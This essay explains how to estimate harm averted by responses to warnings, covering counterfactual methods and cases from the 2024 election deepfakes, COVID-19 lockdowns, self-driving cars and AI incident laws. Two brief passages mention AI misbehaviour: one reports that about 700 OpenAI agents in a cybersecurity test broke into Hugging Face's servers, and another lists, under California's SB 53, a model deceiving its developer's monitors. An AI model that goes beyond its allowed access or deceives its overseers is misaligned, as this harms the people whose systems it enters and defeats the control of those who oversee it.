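# Estimating the harm averted when people act on a warning

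## What it takes to count harm that did not happen

Averted harm is the harm that people prevent by acting on a warning. A response is any action they take on the warning, such as passing a law, building a safeguard into a product or changing their own behavior. To estimate how much harm a response averted, an evaluator compares the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred to the same people, or in the same place, without the response. Nobody can observe what would have happened, known as the counterfactual, so every estimate of averted harm depends on a method for estimating it. Epidemiologists, economists and safety engineers have developed such methods for subjects such as vaccines, road laws and nuclear plants, and the same problem now comes up for AI safeguards and AI laws.

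### The deepfakes of 2024

The 2024 US election is a fairly clear example of the difficulty. It was the first held when AI image, audio and video generators were in wide public use, and experts warned that deepfakes (synthetic media that show real people doing or saying things they never did) would mislead voters or keep them at home. In January, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. Tuquero (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted sixteen states with new laws on AI in elections, many of which required disclaimers on synthetic media close to an election. Meta required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI. OpenAI barred campaigns from using its services and stopped its tools from producing images of real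 people.

Deepfakes then did little of the predicted harm to elections. Plenty of misinformation went viral, but most of it took old forms such as text posts and images out of context. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told reporters that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way", according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024).

Some observers credited the response. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Tuquero that deepfake detection, public awareness and outright bans all mattered. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, credited both public policy and the AI companies' own rules, and wanted lawmakers to make the voluntary measures mandatory. Others thought there had been little to prevent. Paul Barrett of New York University told Tuquero that generative AI had turned out to be unnecessary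 for misleading voters. Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress, had already written after the primaries of an "imagined election catastrophe."

One would expect a quiet election if the measures worked, but also if the danger was small. A commentary in The Japan Times (2025) conceded that the reason for AI's limited effect was "not entirely clear."

Most of the evidence on either side describes the world with the measures in place, so it reveals little about what would have happened without them. Meta and OpenAI said that their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, but that count doesn't show how many of the images would have misled anyone, or how many users made them with another tool. The case for crediting the state laws is weaker, since Governing's *Concerns About AI Election Impacts Are Overblown (So Far)* found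 that they went largely unenforced, though a law can deter people without prosecutions.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines 78 recorded uses of AI in elections around the world and finds no deceptive intent in 39 of them. But these cases occurred while the safeguards were running, so the small number cannot show how many there would have been otherwise. The paper also estimates that the content in each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. If deception was already that cheap, blocking AI tools probably prevented little of it. A possible reply is that a few hundred dollars per fake adds up over thousands of fakes, whereas the Biden robocall took twenty minutes to make and cost a dollar. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer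 that audiences are scarce and AI does not make distribution any cheaper. Unlike the count of cases, this argument addresses the right quantity, which is the amount of deception there would be without the safeguards.

The pattern is much older than AI. The economist Alex Tabarrok observed in *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that the more people believe a warning beforehand, the less credit its author gets afterward. One critic of Tabarrok's work had called the ozone warnings of the 1980s exaggerated, but the expected skin cancers did not appear partly because a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The paradox is not evidence for any particular warning, because someone who raised a false alarm can also point to the calm that followed and say that the response worked.

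### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe harm that did not happen using the potential outcomes framework, which *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces to work on randomized experiments in the 1920s. Y(1) is the harm that occurs with the response, and Y(0) is the harm that occurs without it, for the same unit (a person, a platform, a state) over the same period. A unit either gets the response or does not, so at most one of the two can be observed. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Inference* (2017) treats the whole subject as a missing-data problem because half of the potential outcomes are always missing.

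Averted harm is the difference between the two, added up over the period of interest:

$$A = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ Y_t(0) - Y_t(1) \right]$$

Here t is the day, month or year, and T is the last one counted. A positive A means that the response prevented harm. Most papers instead report the effect as Y(1) minus Y(0), so a policy that saved 40 lives has an effect of −40 in those papers.

Suppose a town hears a forecast of dangerous heat and opens cooling centers. The evaluator expected 100 deaths without them, and 60 people die. The 60 is a count from death certificates. The 100 is an estimate, and the result follows it closely:

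| Deaths expected without the response, Y(0) | Deaths observed, Y(1) | Averted harm | Effect as most papers report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | −40 |
| 70 | 60 | 10 | −10 |
| 50 | 60 | −10 | +10 |

An error in Y(0), the expected harm without the warning, changes the estimate of averted harm by the same amount. Because averted harm is usually smaller than Y(0), the error is usually larger in proportion. If 60 people die in a heat wave after cooling centers open, lowering Y(0) by 30 percent, from 100 deaths to 70, cuts the estimate of deaths averted by 75 percent, from 40 to 10. If Y(0) is 50, the centers appear to have caused 10 deaths. The estimate also depends on T, the period over which deaths are counted. If the centers only delayed 15 of the deaths by a month, a count that stops when the heat breaks includes those 15 as averted, but a count that runs through the following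 month does not.

Evaluators cannot identify which residents were saved, because they cannot observe what would have happened to each resident if that person had responded differently to the warning. They can only estimate totals and averages for groups.

### Getting from data to the missing number

Suppose 60 people die during a heat wave in a town that opened cooling centers. Estimating how many deaths the centers averted requires an estimate of how many people would have died without them. One could use a neighboring town of the same size that had the same weather, opened no cooling centers and lost 100 people. The comparison gives 40 averted deaths only if we assume the first town would also have lost 100 people without its centers. Economists and statisticians call this an identifying assumption because it lets the available data determine the quantity of interest, and it can fail in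 several ways.

A confounder is something that affects both whether a unit responds and how much harm it suffers. Perhaps the town with cooling centers is also richer and has more air conditioning, and would have lost only 70 people even without the centers. The comparison then counts 30 deaths prevented by air conditioning as deaths prevented by the centers. Confounding can also hide a benefit. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating US state policies, notes that states with high overdose death rates may be more likely to pass laws meant to reduce overdoses. A naive comparison would find more deaths in the states with the laws.

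Spillover occurs when the response affects units that the evaluator has counted as untreated. If people from the neighboring town use the cooling centers, deaths fall in that town too, and the difference between the towns understates the centers' effect. If a response moves harm to the untreated units, as when a platform bans a group of scammers and they move to a competitor, the comparison overstates the harm averted.

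Anticipation is a change in behavior before the official start. Residents who hear the forecast may stay indoors for days before the first center opens. An evaluator who takes those days as the baseline starts from a figure that is already too low and finds too small a benefit. A rush to beat a ban has the opposite effect, since it raises harm just before the start date. (The warning can change behavior with no official response at all, which is a reason to define the two separately.)

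Evaluators cannot check these assumptions directly, because that would require the missing Y(0), so they usually run a placebo test instead. They repeat the analysis where no response occurred and count how often it produces an effect at least as large as their original estimate. If 6 of 20 pairs of towns without cooling centers also differ by 40 deaths or more, then a gap of 40 is weak evidence that the centers saved lives. Another version compares the original towns on an outcome that the response could not have affected, such as deaths in the month before the forecast. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) explains that the true effect on such an outcome is zero. A large gap in that month would mean that the towns already differed before the forecast. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) classifies these tests by whether the evaluator changes the outcome,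 the treatment or the population.

Passing a placebo test proves less about a study than people often suppose, though failing one counts against it. Stone and colleagues make this point about parallel trends, the assumption that treated and comparison units would have changed by the same amount without the response. Similar trends before the response are reassuring but can't confirm the assumption, because it concerns the period afterward, when nobody can observe what the treated units would have done without the response.

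### More data does not always help

Published estimates usually come with an interval, which normally covers only the uncertainty from sampling, meaning chance variation in a limited number of observations. Readers tend to take it as the full range of doubt. In the heat example, if deaths vary like rare independent events, the standard deviation of each count is about its square root, so roughly 8 for the 60 deaths and 10 for the 100. The difference of 40 then has a 95 percent interval of about 15 to 65. With a hundred such pairs of towns, the interval for the average difference shrinks to about 37.5 to 42.5.

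Suppose that all hundred towns with cooling centers also had more air conditioning, and would have lost 70 people each without the centers. The centers then averted 10 deaths per town. The interval is now very narrow around the wrong answer, and a thousand more pairs would narrow it further. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), the economist Charles Manski follows Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term identification. Manski distinguishes statistical problems, which diminish as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which can be solved only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data, such as a survey of air conditioners.

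If 60 people died and an evaluator can defend only the claim that between 50 and 100 would have died without the response, the evaluator can still report that the response averted between −10 and 40 deaths. Few evaluators publish ranges like that. Manski calls the habit of giving exact policy estimates on assumptions too weak to support them "incredible certitude", and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists the forms he has identified. One is dueling certitudes, in which analysts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. The argument over the 2024 election is similar, though its participants mostly gave no numbers.

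### Four sources for Y(0)

The most useful way to sort methods for estimating averted harm is by where they get their figure for the harm that would have occurred if people had not acted on the warning.

- Other units. The evaluator takes Y(0) from people, platforms or places that did not get the response, like the neighboring town. Randomization is the best version, because chance decides who gets the response and confounders balance out on average. Without it, evaluators compare jurisdictions that acted at different times, or units just either side of a legal cutoff, or they build a weighted blend of untreated places. Spillover is a threat to all of these, randomized or not.
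- The same unit earlier. The evaluator projects the town's own past deaths forward and treats the projection as Y(0). This needs no second town. It does need the old trend to have continued, and the estimate absorbs anything else that changed at the same time.
- A model of the mechanism. The evaluator calculates Y(0) from how the harm arises, for instance from the number of elderly residents and the death rate at each temperature. Models can cover harms that have not happened yet, including accidents known only from their early stages. The answer is then only as good as the equations and the numbers in them.
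- Human judgment. People who know the subject state what they think would have happened, ideally as a probability or a range. This is always possible, and it is the hardest to check.

Studies often combine these methods, and the circumstances of the response rule some of them out. Stone and colleagues point out that a federal law that takes effect in every state at once leaves no state without the law to use as a comparison.

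Each source has problems in the deepfake case. An evaluator could compare the sixteen states that passed laws with the other thirty-four, but the robocall ban and the platforms' rules applied in all fifty, so the comparison could at best measure what the state laws added. Earlier elections are a poor guide to 2024 because the public did not have the tools. Later ones are also a poor guide because the use of AI in campaigns has changed so much. The spending that Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. A model would need the number of fakes that people would have made without the safeguards, the audience for each one and its effect on voters, but only rough guesses exist for any of these. The remaining source is judgment, which Schiff and Barrett offered Tuquero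 without giving a numerical estimate.

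## Defining the warning, the response and the world without it

To estimate how much harm the election safeguards of 2024 averted, an evaluator must first specify which safeguards they mean, what counts as harm, whose harm counts, over what period, and what they are comparing the real election with. These choices define the estimand, the exact quantity being estimated. Two evaluators with the same data can reach very different totals if they choose differently, and an evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the data can more or less choose the total.

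Epidemiologists have the closest thing to a standard list of what to define. In a method called target trial emulation, researchers with only observational data describe the randomized trial they would have liked to run, then copy it as closely as the data allow. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* describes a 21-item checklist from 2025 that requires them to state who is eligible, which treatments they compare, when follow-up starts and ends, which outcomes they count and how they will analyze them. Many observational studies need this kind of planning. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, in which 70 percent had at least one bias caused by the investigators' own design.

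### What to write down first

People arguing over whether COVID-19 lockdowns worked have used different definitions of "lockdown". FactCheck.org's *What We’ve Learned About So-Called ‘Lockdowns’ and the COVID-19 Pandemic* examines a widely publicized working paper by Steve Hanke and two other economists, who defined a lockdown as at least one compulsory measure, so a mask mandate alone would qualify. Many other people use the word for a stay-at-home order. The epidemiologist Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz thought the evidence was probably weak that stay-at-home orders add much once dozens of other restrictions are in place, but said that virtually all research finds a short-term fall in deaths from at least some compulsory restriction. Both can be true, so whether lockdowns worked depends on which definition is used.

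The harm measured should be close to the damage people care about, such as misled voters rather than refused requests for fake images. The evaluator also has to say whether harm to people outside the jurisdiction counts.

The period matters most when harm is delayed. In one of the working paper's averages, nearly 92 percent of the weight fell on a single study, which related death rates to the policies in force at the same time. Victor Chernozhukov and two other economists reviewed that study for FactCheck.org. They pointed out that people who die of COVID-19 caught it weeks earlier, so today's policy can't affect today's deaths, and the study could show only that places with many deaths adopt strict policies. Their quick reanalysis suggested that stricter policies in the past predicted slower growth in deaths.

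### Three worlds without the law

The choice of alternative world can change the answer more than any of these. Suppose a health agency warns of an outbreak, people begin to stay home, the government closes businesses by law, and 1,600 people die. With invented numbers, an evaluator could compare that toll with three different worlds:

| Alternative world | Deaths in it | Deaths observed | Averted harm |
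|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reacts to the outbreak at all | 5,000 | 1,600 | 3,400 |
| People take precautions, but no law passes | 2,600 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| People take precautions, and the same law passes three weeks later | 1,900 | 1,600 | 300 |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The 3,400 is the effect of everything that people and governments did about the outbreak, the 1,000 is what the law added to private caution, and the 300 is the effect of passing the law promptly rather than later. Comparing the law with a weaker one, instead of a later one, would give another figure. It would be a mistake to credit the law with the full 3,400.

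Warnings often describe a world in which nobody reacts, so it's easy to mistake their projections for what would have happened without the policy being evaluated. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million US deaths without any control measures or spontaneous changes in behavior, a scenario they called unlikely. Anyone who subtracts the actual toll from that projection credits the government with every precaution Americans took on their own.

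Published lockdown estimates differ in the same way. The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted in 11 European countries does not account for voluntary changes in behavior. Hanke and his coauthors instead compared compulsory measures with recommendations alone, and put the reduction in deaths at 0.2 percent, or 3.5 percent without the disputed study. A CDC study of 37 European countries concluded that those with stricter early policies might have saved several thousand lives relative to countries that adopted similar policies later. The alternative world explains only part of the gap, since the methods and countries also differ and several experts reject the working paper's method altogether, but it is still the first thing to check when two estimates seem to conflict.

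The right comparison for a law is usually a world where people take precautions voluntarily, because the public would not ignore an epidemic if there were no law. If some law was coming anyway, the better comparison is the later or weaker law that would have passed instead.

### From warning to response, and from response to harm

How much harm a response averted and how much of that to credit to the warning are separate questions, because the response might have happened without the warning. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate both the warning's effect on the response and the response's effect on the harm.

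Take the law that averted 1,000 deaths, and suppose it had a 60 percent chance of passing even if the agency had never issued its warning. The warning then raised the chance of the law from 60 percent to 100 percent, and its credit in expectation is

$$(1 - 0.6) \times 1{,}000 = 400 \text{ deaths averted.}$$

The 400 is an average over two possibilities, and nobody will find out which is true. If the law would have passed anyway, the warning averted nothing through it, and otherwise it averted all 1,000.

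The calculation assumes that the unprompted law would have been equally effective. Often it would have come later. If it would have arrived three weeks late, as in the table, it would have averted 700 deaths instead of 1,000. Writing D for the deaths that the actual law averted, D₀ for those that the unprompted law would have averted, and p for the chance of the unprompted law, the warning's credit is

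$$D - p\,D_0 = 1{,}000 - 0.6 \times 700 = 580.$$

Even if the law was certain to come eventually (p = 1), the warning would get credit for averting 300 deaths because it brought the law sooner. With more time, legislators could also have written a better law. If that law would have averted 1,200 deaths, the credit falls to 280.

The weakest estimate is usually p. Researchers can rarely observe the same legislature without the warning, so p tends to come from judgment. If the narrowest defensible range for p is 30 to 90 percent, the credit in the simple version runs from 700 deaths down to 100, even with a precise estimate of the law's effect.

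The first formula counts only the warning's effect through the law. If the warning also persuaded people to stay home, it deserves credit for some of the 2,400 deaths that private precautions averted in the example. The credit given to separate warnings also doesn't add up to their combined effect. If two agencies issue the same warning and either one would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each gets zero credit, although together they may have averted 1,000 deaths. Analysts therefore have to specify which other warnings remain in the alternative world.

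### Fear and legal orders in the spring of 2020

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, the economists Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) measured how much American shoppers reacted to the pandemic before any law made them. They used location records from about 45 million phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries from March to mid-May 2020. They collected stay-at-home orders by county because many counties acted before their states did.

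Visits to businesses fell by about 60 percent. A simple regression of visits on whether the county had an order in force suggests that orders cut visits by about half. But the spread of the virus confounds this estimate, because it both frightened shoppers and led governments to issue orders. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore compared businesses in the same week and the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but in counties with different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island were under Illinois's order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, had none. Shoppers on both sides of the river presumably had much the same fears, so the difference in visits between the two sides is an estimate of how much the order itself reduced them.

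The order added little. Its estimated effect falls to just over 7 percent, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute only 7 of the 60 points to legal restrictions. Even that may be too high, because a 7 percent cut to traffic that fear had already reduced to about 44 percent of normal removes only about 3 points of normal traffic. The estimate was similar when they split the sample, at about 7 percent in zones that bordered a place with no order and about 8 percent in zones where the orders differed only in timing. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5 percent.

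In the table's terms, this is a comparison with the world in which people take precautions and no law passes. It is good evidence that the world in which nobody reacts was never a realistic alternative to the orders. The study does not measure the first link, from warning to response, because it has no places that went unwarned, so the other 53 points can't be read as the effect of the warnings. Shoppers were also reacting to deaths nearby, which by the paper's rough calculation could account for about half of the total decline.

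The 7 percent could be too low. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may take a lockdown as a sign of how severe the outbreak is. If people in Davenport also stayed home because they heard about the Illinois order, the comparison leaves out that part of the order's effect. Shoppers who crossed the border or rushed out before the order would bias the estimate upward, but Goolsbee and Syverson checked for both and found no evidence of either.

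Legal restrictions had a larger role in other studies. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, found in panel regressions for 42 countries that the strictness of lockdowns mattered more for economic growth than the fatality rate did, though their other regressions suggested that fatalities were also important. The border comparison is more convincing for US consumer visits, because comparisons between countries cannot hold fear constant as directly.

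A change in store visits also doesn't measure the change in deaths. Orders that closed restaurants and bars cut visits there by almost 30 percent and raised visits to other food stores by 27 percent, which could change the risk of infection considerably while barely changing total visits. In the simulations of *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, closing all non-essential activities cut deaths by 35 percent and raised unemployment by 64 percent, while greater fear of infection cut deaths by 50 percent and raised unemployment by only 40 percent. So the orders' share of the lost business need not equal their share of the deaths averted. A small effect on visits doesn't mean that the orders were a mistake, either. Syverson argues in Chicago Booth's *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse* that people take care only until the inconvenience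 outweighs their own risk, ignoring the risk they pose to others.

### When did the response begin?

Much of the fall in visits came before most of the orders, so the week before an order is a poor baseline. The same problem arises when people know a law is coming and respond before it takes effect.

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, deal with it by treating the decision to adopt a policy and its implementation as two separate causes. Suppose a state with 100 head injuries a month decides in January to require motorcycle helmets from July. Some riders buy helmets early, so injuries fall to 90 in the spring, and after July they fall to 70. A neighboring state with no such law stays at 100 throughout. Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the neighbor's change from the state's own, gives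 an effect of −20 if the evaluator uses spring as the baseline. The full effect is −30. In general,

$$\text{estimate} = \text{effect of the law} - \psi,$$

where ψ is the effect of the decision on harm before the law starts, here −10. If riders had instead enjoyed one last spring without helmets and injuries had risen to 110, ψ would be +10 and the estimate would be −40, which is too large. The formula holds if the decision always leads to the law and affects later injuries only through it, and if the two states would have followed parallel trends had neither decided to act.

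A common remedy for early reactions is to measure the effect from the announcement. The quantity being estimated is then the effect of deciding on the law, including early reactions, which is often what people want to know. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, dated a US law to its passage by the House, three weeks before its enactment, and tried an even earlier date when activity on one site diverged sooner. Another remedy is to drop the data from just before the start date, but Gong (2021) objects in *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* that this requires knowing how far ahead people began to react, which is usually unknown.

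The right date depends on what the evaluator wants to credit. For a law, it is the first day people could reasonably expect the law. For a warning, it is the day of the warning, even if the law came a year later. The date should come from the public record and not from a graph of the harm, because an evaluator who looks for the point where harm starts to fall will usually find one.

### Registering the choices in advance

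The same temptation affects every choice in this section, and evaluators can guard against it by recording their choices in a public registry before they see the results. How detailed the record is matters more than the act of registering. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. It found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Registrations with a full analysis plan did show signs of less p-hacking, but many of the others were too vague to limit which analyses researchers could run.

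Most evaluations of laws are not randomized trials, and Clemens and Strain (2021), who study minimum wages, note that economists have seldom used such plans outside experiments. Part of the difficulty is that the data often exist already, so readers have to trust that the evaluator hasn't looked at them. A law with a future start date avoids this problem because its outcomes have not happened yet.

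Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which took effect on December 10, 2025, gave evaluators that opportunity. According to *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed more than 4,000 children and parents in the weeks before that date and has committed to publishing its analysis plans in a public registry. Because the regulator also enforces the law it is evaluating, it has agreed that its academic partners may publish whatever they find. The study protocol, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, lists the outcomes, which range from children's digital habits to their wellbeing and family life.

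The baseline may still be late, because Parliament passed the law in 2024 and any family that changed its habits over the following year had done so before the survey began. The two-year evaluation is also short, since the eSafety Commissioner expects some effects to take five to ten years. The ban applies nationwide, so there are no exempt Australian children of the same age to compare them with. The evaluators plan to compare children who comply with children who don't, but the two groups probably differ in ways that also affect wellbeing, and registering the comparison in advance won't remove those differences.

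## Measuring harm when reporting and use are changing

A registered plan fixes which harm an evaluator will count, but the evaluator can only count harm that somebody recorded. Recorded harm often changes for reasons unrelated to danger, such as growth in the number of users or in the attention that journalists and regulators pay. With AI, both tend to happen at once. To a first approximation,

$$R = E \times r \times q,$$

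where R is the number of recorded incidents, E is exposure (the amount of use that could produce harm, such as miles driven or conversations held), r is the harm per unit of exposure, and q is the chance that a harmful event gets into the record.

Suppose a robotaxi company improves its software after a safety warning, while its service grows and the press takes more interest in it. With invented numbers:

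| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips (E) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Injuries per million trips (r) | 20 | 10 | × ½ |
| Share of injuries in the record (q) | 25% | 50% | × 2 |
| Actual injuries (E × r) | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Recorded injuries (R) | 50 | 150 | × 3 |

Recorded injuries tripled even though each trip became half as dangerous. Actual injuries rose by half, from 200 to 300, but 30 million trips at the old level of risk would have injured 600 people, so the new software averted 300 injuries. This assumes that trips would have tripled even without the software. If the safer software attracted riders, and there would have been only 20 million trips without it, 400 people would have been injured and the software averted 100 injuries.

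### How a reporting law can look harmful

The problem is worse when the response is itself a reporting law, because the law changes q directly. Suppose robotaxis injure 1,200 people a year in some state and a quarter of the injuries are recorded, which makes 300. The state then requires companies to report injuries. Under the extra scrutiny the companies drive more carefully, so injuries fall to 800, but three quarters of those are now recorded. The recorded count doubles to 600 even though injuries fell by a third.

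Comparing the state with a neighbor doesn't help, since q rises only where the law applies. Checking that the two states had similar trends before the law wouldn't reveal this problem. If an evaluator can show only that the law multiplied reporting by somewhere between 1.5 and 4, injuries could have done anything from rising by a third to falling by half.

Records of AI incidents could show a large jump of this kind. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used automated text analysis to code 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. Companies' internal monitoring had detected only 5 percent of them, and outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers had found the rest. The database probably misses many failures that companies found and fixed privately, and a reporting duty would bring some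 of those into the record. Of the cases serious enough for the EU AI Act's reporting rule, 82.9 percent showed no sign of a formal report. But the sample begins in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act, so this figure doesn't measure how many companies broke the rule.

### Media reports and mandatory reports of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are one of the few AI products for which researchers can compare a media-based record with a mandatory one. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the DMV's collision reports with the vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The paper calls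 this 85 months, although the dates span 74. The database recorded at most 4 incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions.

The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so each accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Slow news coverage does not explain the weak correlation, because shifting the media series by up to six months in either direction never produced a statistically significant one. The best fit, a shift of two months, raised the correlation only to 0.199.

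Abraham and colleagues also used each record separately to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3 percent of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062.$$

The test is somewhat harsh because the database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months. Those months were assigned to a phase that no DMV month fell into, so the two records could not have agreed in more than 46 percent of months. In the other 39 months, they agreed about 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance, which is still poor.

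Some of the disagreement comes from what the records cover rather than from reporting. The media database covers incidents outside California and includes allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, while the DMV counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Either way, the media series is a bad measure of collisions. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, its collisions in the DMV records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the media database rose slightly because coverage surged, but the rise was within the noise, as were the paper's results for the other vehicle events it tested.

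Abraham and colleagues also used the DMV's mileage data to adjust for exposure. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would total about 1.1 over the four years. The p-value was 0.274, which implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.065 to +0.019 a month, so the data are also consistent with a rising rate.

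Abraham and colleagues think the result suggests that growth in driving, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. I would put little weight on the slope even as a suggestion, because it corrects for E but not for q. If reporters lost interest in minor robotaxi mishaps as the cars became familiar, the rate would fall even if safety didn't change. The numerator also includes incidents from other states, while the denominator includes only California miles. Collisions reported to the DMV would be a better numerator.

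The paper has better support for its broader conclusion that its statistical methods could not recover the DMV's picture of risk from media reports alone. Abraham and colleagues warn that incident reports without information about deployment will probably make AI look more hazardous when it is only more common. They propose that panels of experts combine the reports with knowledge of the industry. In a trial of this idea, they used the database to identify Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's entry and exit. They acknowledge that these are changes in deployment, so the trial suggests that experts can recover something about E from news reports, but not that they can recover r.

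### What counts as an incident

The recorded count also depends on the definition of an incident, and definitions for AI differ widely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The OECD, whose monitor also tracks news reports, and the EU AI Act both require actual harm. The Act's "serious incidents" are deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

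California's law on frontier AI (the most computationally expensive models), the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 is one of four things:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident
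- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act now has the same four categories. Going by the wording alone, the definitions would treat four hypothetical events like this:

| Event | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
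|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hiring system unlawfully rejects women | Yes | Yes | No |
| A robotaxi almost hits a pedestrian | Yes | No | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer's monitors, which materially raises catastrophic risk but harms nobody | Possibly | No | Yes |

The EU and California incident series would have no events in common, so a safeguard could eliminate every incident in one and leave the other unchanged.

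In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A California emergency-services official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An analysis by LawAI, a legal research group, found that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If the state widens the definition of a reportable incident, recorded incidents will probably rise that year whether or not AI becomes more dangerous.

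Under the present definition, there may be too few incidents to evaluate the law. If critical safety incidents would occur on average once every five years without it, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance of a decade with none. The state will also release little detail. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and provides for one anonymized, aggregated report a year, starting in January 2027.

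New York's figures will not be fully comparable with California's, even though the two states share a definition. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives them 72 hours, which can start once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Some early reports in New York may therefore describe incidents that turn out not to qualify. New York also changed its definition before collecting any data. The New York State Senate's original version covered certain events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would have included more events that hurt nobody.

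Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. If one faulty update causes a chatbot to give 500 people dangerous advice, the incident count could be 1 or 500. A safeguard that stops the failure after the first case averts 499 harms, but if each failure is counted once, the count is 1 with or without the safeguard.

### Repairing the series

The first correction is to divide reported harm by a measure of exposure. For cars that measure is miles driven, and for chatbots it could be conversations, which the companies can count. Deepfakes have no such record, so Abraham and colleagues built an index from the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of each user's endorsement every two years. Raw deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after adjustment for this index and for public attention, the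 break in the trend came in March 2022. That date held up when they changed the two-year figure, but this doesn't establish that endorsements track use, and the index leaves out commercial tools.

A rate can also fail to show a benefit. Cruise's suspension prevented collisions by taking cars off the road, so collisions per mile could have stayed the same. Whenever the response could change use, evaluators should keep total harm as the outcome and report the rate alongside it to help explain the change.

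Reporting delay always makes recent months look safer than they were, because some of their incidents have not been reported yet. This makes any recent response look more effective than it was. The usual correction divides the count so far by the share of incidents normally reported in that time. If 12 incidents from last month are in the record and 30 percent usually appear within a month, the estimate is 40. In the vehicle data, the average delay was 170 days, and Abraham and colleagues corrected the last six months. For deepfakes, they corrected the last four months, multiplying the most recent month's count by as much as five.

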